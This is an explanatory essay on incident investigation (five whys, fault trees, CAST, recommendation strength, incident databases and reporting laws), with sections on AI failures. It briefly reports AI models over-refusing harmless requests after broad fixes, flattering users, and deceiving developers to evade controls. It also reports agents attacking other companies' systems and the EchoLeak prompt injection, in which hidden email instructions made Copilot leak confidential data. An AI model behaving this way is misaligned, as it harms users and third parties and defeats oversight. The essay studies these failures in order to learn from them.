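The five whys method came from the car maker Toyota. An investigator asks why a problem happened, then why that happened, and so on until the fifth answer, which counts as the root cause. The table shows three chains that the benefits office could follow after the woman lost her hours.

| | Following the form | Following the code | Following the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
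| Why? | The program recorded that she needed nobody to lift her | The program recorded that she needed nobody to lift her | Nobody stopped the cut before it took effect |
| Why? | The nurse typed "2+" | The program turned "2+" into 0 | Clerks don't read the letters before they go out |
| Why? | The nurse didn't know that the field took only whole numbers | The code gives 0 for anything it can't read | The manager thought the program was accurate enough |
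| Why? | The form doesn't mention it | The programmer expected only whole numbers | The trial had matched the nurses' awards 98% of the time |
| Why? | The person who wrote the form left it out | The contract didn't cover unreadable entries | Nobody asked who the other 2% were |
| Fix | Add an instruction beside the lifting field | Make the program stop and ask a person | Test rare groups of claimants separately |
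| Scope | Case-specific rule | Class-wide rule | General principle |

Every answer in the table is true and each chain has five steps, so the scope depends on which answer the investigator picks near the start, not on depth alone.

*The problem with ‘5 whys’* (Card, 2016) traces several chains of causes behind one error, in which a hospital gave medicine to the wrong patient. One chain runs from a missing wristband to a jammed printer and ends with the printer's design. Another also starts from the wristband but ends with the hospital's belief that such equipment doesn't affect safety. A third starts from two patients with similar names sharing a room and ends with a culture of just getting the job done. A fuller diagram of the error has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes, so a team that settles on one or two root causes addresses less than 3% of those causes.

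That percentage gives every cause equal weight. Card thinks a barcode reader that makes staff identify the patient before giving a drug would probably prevent more of these errors than a better printer, though it too addresses only one of the 75 causes. His stronger objection is to the assumption that the last "why" is the best place to act.

Card gives a corrected version of a story about the Lincoln Memorial that teachers of the method often use. Midges flew into the memorial's brightly lit walls at sunset, and cleaning off the mess with water damaged the stone. Turning the lights on an hour later reduced the midges by about 85%. But tourists who had travelled a long way to photograph the memorial complained every day, and the earlier lighting time was restored. The investigators had found a real cause, but they hadn't considered what else the lights were for.

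### Drawing a fault tree

An engineer who draws a *fault tree* starts with the harm and works down through everything that could produce it. The engineer joins causes with an AND if all of them must happen, and with an OR if any one is enough.

At the benefits office, a claimant wrongly loses hours if the program makes a wrong award and nobody stops it. The program makes a wrong award if it turns an unreadable entry into 0 or has some other fault. The unreadable entry can come from a nurse or a hospital.

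Suppose that in every 1,000 assessments, nurses make 3 unreadable entries that would lower an award, hospitals send 2 more, and other faults cause 1 wrong cut. The program turns every unreadable entry into 0, and nobody reads the letters, so 6 claimants in 1,000 wrongly lose hours. The office can use the tree to compare fixes before it pays for any.

| Fix | Wrong cuts per 1,000 assessments |
|---|---|
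| None | 6.0 |
| Clerks check the lifting field, the source of one in six of the nurses' unreadable entries | 5.5 |
| Clerks check every handwritten field | 3.0 |
| The program stops at any unreadable entry | 1.0 |
| Clerks read every letter that cuts hours, and catch 90% of the mistakes | 0.6 |
| The program stops, and clerks read the letters | 0.1 |

Reading the letters does better than repairing the code because it comes after every fault in the tree. But the 90% may be optimistic, because if the letter gives only the new number of hours, a clerk has no reason to suspect that 19 should be 42.

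A fault tree ends at events that the engineer can list and, ideally, count. "A nurse types an unreadable entry" qualifies, but "the manager trusted an average" doesn't, because it happened once and underlies the whole tree. The method therefore tends to produce class-wide rules. The category "other faults" covers everything the engineer hasn't thought of, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess.

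### Mapping who controls what

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a method that treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator states the rule that should have held, maps who was supposed to enforce it and what information came back to them, and asks why each person's decision seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses in the system as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that nobody noticed.

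For the benefits office, the rule might be that nobody loses care because of an answer that the program couldn't read.

| Who | Job | What they assumed | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Describe the claimant's needs | The office would understand "2+" | The field took only whole numbers |
| Programmer | Turn answers into hours | Every answer would be a whole number | What nurses really write |
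| Clerk | Send out the awards | Someone had checked the figures | The claimant's previous hours |
| Manager | Decide whether the program is safe to use | Every claimant had a 98% chance of the right hours | How it did on unusual claimants |
| State department | Decide when an office may cut care | Claimants would complain about mistakes | How many lost hours and never rang |

Nobody in the table was careless, but each lacked information that someone else had or could have collected. An investigator would probably conclude that the office needs a way for news of odd cases to reach the people who rely on the average. This is close to the general principle, but it gives five people specific jobs.

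An investigation extends only as far as the boundary the investigator draws around the system. One limited to the office would miss the state department's rules about cutting care, but one that includes the legislature could go from a single telephone call to a proposal for a new law before anyone has counted the incorrect awards.

Card quotes Leveson's view that the five whys is perhaps the most simplistic way to analyse an accident. He lists CAST among the methods investigators should consider instead because it suits complex systems better, but he presents no evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents. CAST also takes far more work than the five whys. A small office could reasonably start with several chains of whys and save CAST for failures that could have killed someone.

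### Why investigations stop early

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes eight weaknesses in how hospitals investigate incidents. The first is the name "root cause analysis", which implies that there is one cause to find. The investigators are usually local staff, not specialists, and must finish within 60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States. A team may stop at a cause that suits everyone, and leave out any that the hospital lacks the power to fix.

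Some causes also lie with outside suppliers, which a hospital can't order to change anything, whereas its nurses' typing is within its control. The benefits office would likewise have to find something it could control if its vendor refused to alter the code.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise reports that analyses often stop at human error without looking for its causes. The problem may be worse for rare failures. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, cites work concluding that root cause analysis is ill-suited to rare, complex events such as suicide, for which investigators seldom find a root cause.

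Peerally and colleagues describe a case at a large hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The surgeon had brought the right lens into the room, but an assistant had brought in the wrong one. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for choosing the lens, ran training, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into another patient's eye, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

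A single repeat can't show how much the plan helped, since the hospital may have done thousands of these operations in between. But every part of the plan relied on people being more careful, and the protocol made the operation depend more on one person.

Peerally and colleagues still consider root cause analysis promising. They recommend using professional investigators and analysing incidents in groups more often. A badly designed product might look like one nurse's slip in a single department, but the design problem might become obvious when incidents from 50 hospitals are analysed together. They also warn that studying incidents one at a time can lead an organisation to spend heavily on preventing one very rare event while the conditions that allowed it remain.

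### How strong the recommendations are

Safety specialists grade recommendations by how much each one relies on people's memory and care. The United States Department of Veterans Affairs rates changes to equipment, buildings or the process itself as strong. It rates checklists, audits and revised policies as intermediate, and reminders and training sessions as typically weak.

In *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), Lea, Lawton and colleagues applied this scale to 4,579 recommendations that hospital staff had made after investigations. Only 223 (about 5%) were strong, and only 16 were forcing functions, which make the wrong action impossible. None of the 11 studies in their review described a method for getting from findings to recommendations. An earlier review they cite rated 80% of recommendations weak. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that the most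 common results of investigations at one American hospital were training and reinforcement of existing policy.

These grades are predictions. Lea and colleagues found that most of the research judged recommendations by their place on a scale, and that few studies reported fully on whether the incidents happened again. A machine that blocks the wrong drug very plausibly prevents more errors than a poster, but the 5% measures how often hospitals choose such machines, not how many failures they prevent.

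Strength is also separate from scope, and an office can get one right and the other wrong.

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | Remind nurses to type whole numbers in the lifting field | Remind staff that good averages can hide bad results |
| **Strong** | Make the lifting field reject anything but a whole number | Make the program unable to cut hours while any answer is unreadable |

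A weak reminder with a wide scope is probably the easier of the two errors to miss, because it sounds like a deep lesson. Staff may fully agree with it and still do nothing differently.

Hospitals also carry out only 45% to 70% of recommendations, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. At those rates, an action that would halve repeat failures wherever it was carried out would prevent only 23% to 35% of them on average.

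### Investigating an AI agent

Investigators can read the line of code that turned "2+" into 0. With an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself and often runs on a language model, there may be no such line. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate such systems that draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They look for causes in three places:

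- *System factors* stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and methods, the standing instructions that its developer wrote, and the *scaffolding*, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with false information.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in the agent's work. It may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour and don't claim that an agent thinks as people do.

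The scope of the lesson depends on which part failed, as it did with the two contractors who built on the same model. Suppose the benefits office replaces its program with an agent that reads the nurses' notes, and the agent takes "2+" to mean a score of 2 out of 10. The cause could be the model's training, the vendor's standing instructions or one hospital's unusual note formatting. If it is the formatting, the problem may be limited to that hospital.

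Investigators need records to tell these explanations apart. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including any written reasoning. They also recommend that developers document each version and its changes, and keep details of every tool the agent used. Incident reports would include the exact version, the tools, and the logs with private information removed, and investigators could ask for the rest.

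Some of these records are soon deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for no storage. An agent's mistake about an award's end date could be discovered a year later, after the log that would explain it had been deleted.

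Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's email. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and cause Copilot to reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Outsiders can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for the user's own request or identified it as malicious and obeyed anyway. They therefore can't judge whether the fix covers every hidden instruction or only emails like the researchers'.

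Full logs wouldn't settle every case. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. They also quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes in an April 2025 update, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to make one of its models flatter users. An investigator who tested those changes one at a time might have cleared them all. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that investigators who use it find better fixes.

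### Blocking one label

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

Wired magazine tested the app in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures. It could find many animals, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. In 2023 the New York Times ran a similar test with a small collection that included several kinds of ape and monkey. Google's app still couldn't find the gorillas. Apple's photo app couldn't find most primates either, so Apple may have drawn the same lesson from Google's failure.

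The block has worked as a case-specific rule. The app can't repeat that insult if it never uses the word, so the block also counts as a strong action on the hospital scale. But it doesn't help the app recognise people with dark skin, and it wouldn't prevent a different insulting label. Google may also have improved the underlying model, but a tester can't find out while the block is in place.

Google told the New York Times that the benefit of such labels didn't outweigh the risk of harm. That is a reasonable judgement for a photo album, where few people need to find gorillas and another such mistake would be deeply hurtful, but it would make no sense for a program that counts wildlife. A narrow rule is easiest to defend when it takes little away from users and the people who adopt it record that the cause has not been fixed.

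### Searching for variants

When someone reports a flaw, security engineers often work out what mistake produced it, search the rest of the code for the same mistake, and repair every instance. At the benefits office, a programmer would search for every place where the code gives 0 when it can't read a value. This search would find the entries from hospitals, which a rule about handwriting misses. It would not find the fault that ended the man's award a month early, unless the same mistake caused it.

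Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, counted how often software companies had missed such variants. She studied flaws that attackers were exploiting before the companies had released a fix. Of the 24 found in 2020, 6 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Of the 18 found in the first half of 2022, at least 9 were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. Google counted 41 for the whole of 2022, of which 17 were variants of previously reported flaws.

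Some of the patches had been case-specific rules. For one flaw in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, the companies had blocked the route that the sample attack took but left the underlying mistake, so attackers found another route. The patch for a flaw in Apple's iOS checked that a number wasn't too large but not that it wasn't too small. Stone concluded that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the attacks she counted in early 2022.

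These figures don't mean that half of all patches fail. If companies had patched 1,000 flaws and attackers had exploited variants of 9, fewer than 1% of the patches would have left a variant that anyone used. Attackers may also look near old flaws because a patch shows them where the weak code is. That is a good reason to search for variants in security, but it applies less to the benefits office, where nobody is looking for fields that the program misreads. Stone could also count only detected attacks.

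### Leaving room for error

A general principle doesn't identify a fault to repair, so organisations usually act on it by adding a margin or a human check. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes may design it to hold 20, in case the estimate is wrong for a reason nobody has thought of. After a program mistakenly made a large cut to a woman's 42 hours of weekly care, a benefits office could limit any single cut to 4 hours a week. Under that limit, her hours would have fallen only to 38, and the office would have had time to find the mistake. The drawback is that people who need much less care would keep the extra hours for a while.

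The table compares a fix of each kind on the failures that the office knows about.

| Fix | The woman's "2+" | A hospital's "n/a" | The man's early end date | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lifting field accepts only whole numbers | Prevents it | Misses it | Misses it | Almost nothing |
| The program stops at any unreadable entry | Prevents it | Prevents it | Misses it | Staff time for each query |
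| Staff ring every claimant before care falls or stops | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it | Thousands of calls |

Only the broadest fix could catch all three failures, but it is the least certain to catch any given one. The office could sensibly adopt all three fixes, since the first two reliably stop the known faults and leave fewer mistakes for the callers to find.

A human check works only if the person can disagree with the program. Suppose a nurse reviews the 300 largest cuts each year at $100 each, and 30 of them are wrong. A nurse who assesses the claimant before seeing the program's answer might catch 27, at about $1,100 per mistake caught, while one who sees the answer first and tends to accept it might catch 15, at $2,000 each. The review would also miss the man whose award ended early, because his weekly hours never changed. Every check is triggered by something, so even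 a precaution that staff adopt out of general distrust covers only some cases.

### Whether corrections to language models carry over

Developers usually correct a language model by training it further, which changes millions of numbers at once. Nobody can tell from those changes how far the correction generalises, so developers have to test the model on cases they left out of the training.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure and tried them on small models. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The agents were usually scored on three to five tests of the same failure, using the geometric mean of the improvements, which is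 the *n*th root of the product of *n* figures. A method that made 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a test.

The researchers then ran a test that the agents had never seen, and the agents' top method did better on it than the original model for all ten failures. Selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

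Training against a single test gave very different results, with little of the improvement carrying over to other tests. One team worked only on a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model is processing. Its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but only 2.0% on a second test of the same failure, and it did worse than the original model on a third. Three more teams each worked on one test of harmful requests, and the typical agent's best method achieved between 24% and 79% of the possible improvement. When the researchers tried each team's winner on three tests that weren't used to develop it, the average change was close to zero.

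Corrections that were too broad also scored well on the single tests. On two of them, the methods with the largest gains made the model refuse harmless requests too. The researchers used a separate check to reject those methods, which had achieved 80% and 95% of the possible improvement, compared with 29% and 43% for the methods that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required 58%. Without that check, a developer could have mistaken a model that refused nearly everything for one that had learned to recognise dangerous requests.

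Comparing several examples helped in the same way it helped the students who read two stories instead of one. To correct how an agent reads forms, the benefits office could train it on "2+", "n/a" and "two", then test it on "1 or 2" and on ordinary answers it should still accept.

The single-test experiments covered only two of the ten failures, on models that are tiny by current standards, with about 30 minutes of training for each method. The unseen tests were also variants of the same failure, such as deception, so the results don't show whether a fix carries over to other kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues note that correcting one failure can make another worse. When they used an AI agent to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, they had it work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The resulting model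 scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but the agent had trained against the same kind of audit that produced the score, so this didn't test whether the improvement carries over to different tests.

The method also needs existing tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures often have none, which leaves the agents nothing to improve against. Surprising failures are almost always new or rare, so someone has to turn each one into several varied tests before a developer can correct more than the original case.

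### What companies do after AI failures

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works*, collected 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI incidents. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to identify how organisations had responded, and found some action in 6,893 articles (71%). They sorted the actions into 32 types, with up to five for each article.

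They started from a list of 23 types of response that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks, and added nine that kept appearing in news reports. The new types include withdrawing a feature, going to court, paying compensation, investigating the incident and denying responsibility. Of the 23,994 labels the model assigned, 9,629 belonged to the new types. The frameworks had therefore left out much of what happens after a failure, particularly what is done by courts, regulators and companies defending themselves.

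Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion, which is 9,629 divided by the 14,365 labels of the older types. The list of types grew by 39%. The researchers checked a random sample of 300 classified texts by hand and judged accuracy by their own agreement, so the totals are a rough guide to what newspapers report.

Despite its title, the study doesn't measure which mitigations work. It counts a denial of responsibility as a mitigation, although a denial changes nothing about the system. Its list from one article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children includes an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a statement that YouTube acts quickly. The list doesn't show whether children later saw fewer such videos. News articles mostly appear soon after a failure, before anyone can know whether a mitigation worked. A well-known failure can also be covered in many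 articles, while others are covered in one or none.

The counts also don't measure how far organisations extended their lessons. "Withdrawing a feature" could mean blocking one word or closing a whole service, as Air Canada did when it suspended its chatbot after a dispute over a refund worth less than $500. To find out which responses work, researchers would have to return to the same systems later, as reporters did with Google Photos, and test for the original failure and others with the same cause.

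## Records of failures and the lessons drawn from them

Regulators, safety agencies and researchers also keep records of failures so that people who were not there can learn from them. They have to decide which events to include and what to write down about each, and both choices limit what later readers can learn.

### What counts as an incident

A public record's definition of an incident determines whether it would include the woman's case, and whether it would still include the case as a near miss if a clerk had stopped the letter. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions and find that they differ on whether near misses count as incidents.

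The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or a breach of human rights or of laws that protect them. The AI Incident Database also accepts a "near harm event". The EU's AI Act defines only a *serious incident*, which must involve a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights.

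California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, counts four kinds of event as *critical safety incidents*. Two require death or injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or by developers losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

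| Definition | The woman loses 23 hours of care | A clerk stops the letter in time |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Counts if her health suffers or the cut breaches her rights | Doesn't count |
| AI Incident Database | Counts | Counts |
| EU AI Act | Counts if the harm to her health is serious or the cut breaches fundamental-rights law | Doesn't count |
| SB 53 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The table assumes that the benefits program is an AI system. The EU Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and a program that only applies rules written by a programmer may not qualify.

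Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the OECD has a separate term, *hazard*, for events that could lead to harm, and that its public monitor collects these as well as events that have caused harm. In SB 53, only the clause on deception covers events before anyone is hurt. An AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers would fall outside the law unless it had deceived its developer or the break-in had led to death, injury or catastrophe.

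People disagree about whether governments should require reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that requiring them means more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. But a record limited to harm can leave out most cases. When the benefits office searched its stored forms, it found 31 conversions to 0, only one of which had hurt somebody.

Some failures go unrecorded under any definition because nobody notices them. In a study of AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 failures in products that combine several AI components. Teams took 12 minutes on average to detect a crash, but 4.2 days to detect a system that kept running and gave wrong answers.

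### Which reporting duties apply now

| Law | Who must report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | In force, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or essential services | Probably no effect until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others |
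| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the AI Act might one day cover a benefits office in Europe. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A vendor that rewrote the code behind the "2+" fault on the first morning without telling them might therefore break the law.

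Sources disagree about when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still does. The European Parliament and Council then amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says that the duty moved with the other high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus postponed the chapter on which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the Latvian reading is probably right in practice. The Commission has not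 yet published its final guidance on the article.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to tell the European Commission about serious incidents without undue delay. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) describes a report from OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left results and links for one another on a German website for developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. It is not obvious which of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident this caused, so OpenAI may have read the duty broadly or been cautious.

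According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent no formal report about a security incident involving RubyGems, and the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act covered the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but might not cover future incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms, and that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

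European cybersecurity law requires manufacturers to report severe incidents that could weaken a product's protection of important data or functions, even if they have not done so, according to Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A company could therefore have to report a near miss as a security problem when the AI Act would not require it to report the same event as an AI problem.

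In California, a developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymous summary of the reports each year. New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### A reporting system for near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how soon they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on that approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

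The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, responded with a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. Through the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can all send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

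NASA removes details that would identify the people who file reports, and the FAA may not use a report to punish its author. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or people with a recent record of violations.

Expert analysts read the reports. When one describes a hazard that someone could remove, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert to the people responsible, who might be an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer. It can't order them to act. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a database of anonymous reports that anyone can search. The office that receives an alert can quickly learn a narrow lesson, and researchers can search the database for wider ones years later.

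NASA warns, as Kumar and colleagues note, that the reports cannot show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. Suppose that 1,000 pilots stray from their assigned height one year and 10% report it, and that 800 stray the next year and 20% report it. NASA would receive 100 reports and then 160, a rise of 60%, even though the number who strayed fell by 20%. The waiver also skews which events get reported, because it gives a pilot who has broken a rule a strong reason to file but offers nothing to one who only noticed a badly lit sign.

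According to Sidhu and colleagues, nothing comparable is in wide use for AI. A mandatory report goes to the regulator, but United's warning needed to reach another airline, TWA.

### A database that managers rarely opened

NASA has had much less success with lessons from its own projects. Its Lessons Learned Information System is an online collection of short entries, each describing an event and recommending what later projects should do. For example, an engineer who lost a spacecraft to a faulty valve can describe the failure for engineers on other projects.

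After NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the agency's managers. It reported in 2002 that they did not routinely collect or share lessons, and that some were reluctant to admit mistakes. In 2012, NASA's inspector general found that project managers rarely consulted the agency's lessons-learned database or added to it, although NASA's rules required them to. He questioned whether the database was worth the roughly $750,000 a year NASA spent on it.

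Neither audit shows that the lessons were bad or that managers had ignored the underlying problems. Engineers may have learned the same things from colleagues, design standards or reviews. But to use the database, a manager had to stop work and guess which old project resembled the new one. An alert from the aviation system arrives with that connection already made. In the experiments on the radiation problem, most students failed to make such a connection without a hint.

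### One software flaw and its type

Software security uses two lists maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a number, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes the types of mistake that produce flaws.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt traffic. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short message, along with the message's length, and asking for the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If an attacker sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned the letter along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The repaired version compared the stated length with what had arrived and ignored messages where the two did not match.

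| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CVE-2014-0160 | This flaw, in particular versions of OpenSSL |
| CWE-126, buffer over-read | Any program that reads past the end of a block of memory |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | Reading past either end of the block |
| CWE-119 | Any reading or writing outside the block |

Each row states the lesson more broadly than the one before. An administrator needs only the first row to know which versions to replace, but a programmer searching other code for the same mistake needs one of the broader ones.

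MITRE also links Heartbleed to CWE-130, which covers programs that mishandle a stated length that doesn't match the data. The two descriptions suggest different rules for preventing similar failures. A team that focuses on the length will check every length that arrives from outside, while a team that focuses on the out-of-bounds memory read may switch to a programming language that prevents such reads. Both lessons fit Heartbleed, and the list gives no basis for choosing between them.

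Keeping the lists separate lets analysts reclassify a flaw without losing track of it. But the classifications have to be consistent. Kumar and colleagues cite an audit of the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of the flaws on the CVE list, which found that inconsistent entries could change the conclusions people drew from the database.

### Sorting AI failures by cause or by harm

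A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories for sorting recorded failures. The main taxonomies for AI classify failures either by cause or by the damage they did.

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of causes. A coder records what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical fault made it fail, and marks each label as known or potential. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy is more general. It classifies events by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after people started using the system.

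The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a harm taxonomy that separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that could happen. It also requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). MIT has another taxonomy, with 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

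Sorting failures by harm or by cause affects which cases a reader sees together. A list sorted by harm would put the woman's case beside those of the Arkansas claimants whose hours fell because software mishandled diabetes, which is the group that someone campaigning for disabled people needs. A list sorted by cause would put her case beside that of a bank's program that turned an unreadable income into 0, which is the group a programmer needs. A list sorted only by harm therefore gives little help in writing a rule for a whole class of failures.

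Neither kind of record has an obvious place for the general principle about trial averages. Database editors could also record what the people responsible for each incident had expected and why, but they would often have to leave this blank because news reports rarely include it.

Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies but that none covers the whole database. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents, compiled from 5,499 reports. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors reliably fill in basic facts such as the date and the organisation involved, but most entries have little or nothing in the optional fields for cause and harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a separate project, sorts the same incidents with its own two taxonomies.

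Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology taxonomy written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Editors can add new categories, but then they cannot compare new incidents with old ones unless someone sorts the old ones again.

### Why coders disagree

Two people can read the same account of a failure and put it in different categories. Researchers often measure how well two coders agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two coders agree on 80% of incidents and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

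Engineers can classify their own organisation's failures consistently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two people tested a draft rulebook and rewrote the rules that had caused disagreements. Agreement on a later sample of 31 failures was high (kappa = 0.89). But the engineers had only four categories to choose from, such as infrastructure failures, and had the technical details in front of them.

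Outsiders who work from public reports have a harder job. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children. In a random sample of 150, agreement between coders was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, probably because a journalist can describe what happened to a child without knowing what happened inside the software.

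*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three coders each tagged the same five incidents, using as many tags as they wanted. The average overlap between coders, measured as shared tags divided by all tags used, was 0.71. Coders disagreed most about harm, apparently because two of them knew much less about the subject than the third. They also disagreed about how far each incident generalised, and the researchers knew of no standard way to judge that.

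For anyone who wants lessons from a database, disagreement about whether a fault extends to other systems is probably more serious than disagreement about whether lost care counts as harm to health. A better rulebook can settle the question about harm, but deciding whether a fault extends to other systems requires examining those systems, which someone classifying incidents from newspaper articles cannot do.

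CSET designed its taxonomy partly to reduce variation between coders, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still lists that variation as a problem. Some of it reflects real ambiguity. The woman's lost hours, for example, had several causes, so a coder who has to pick one leaves out the others.

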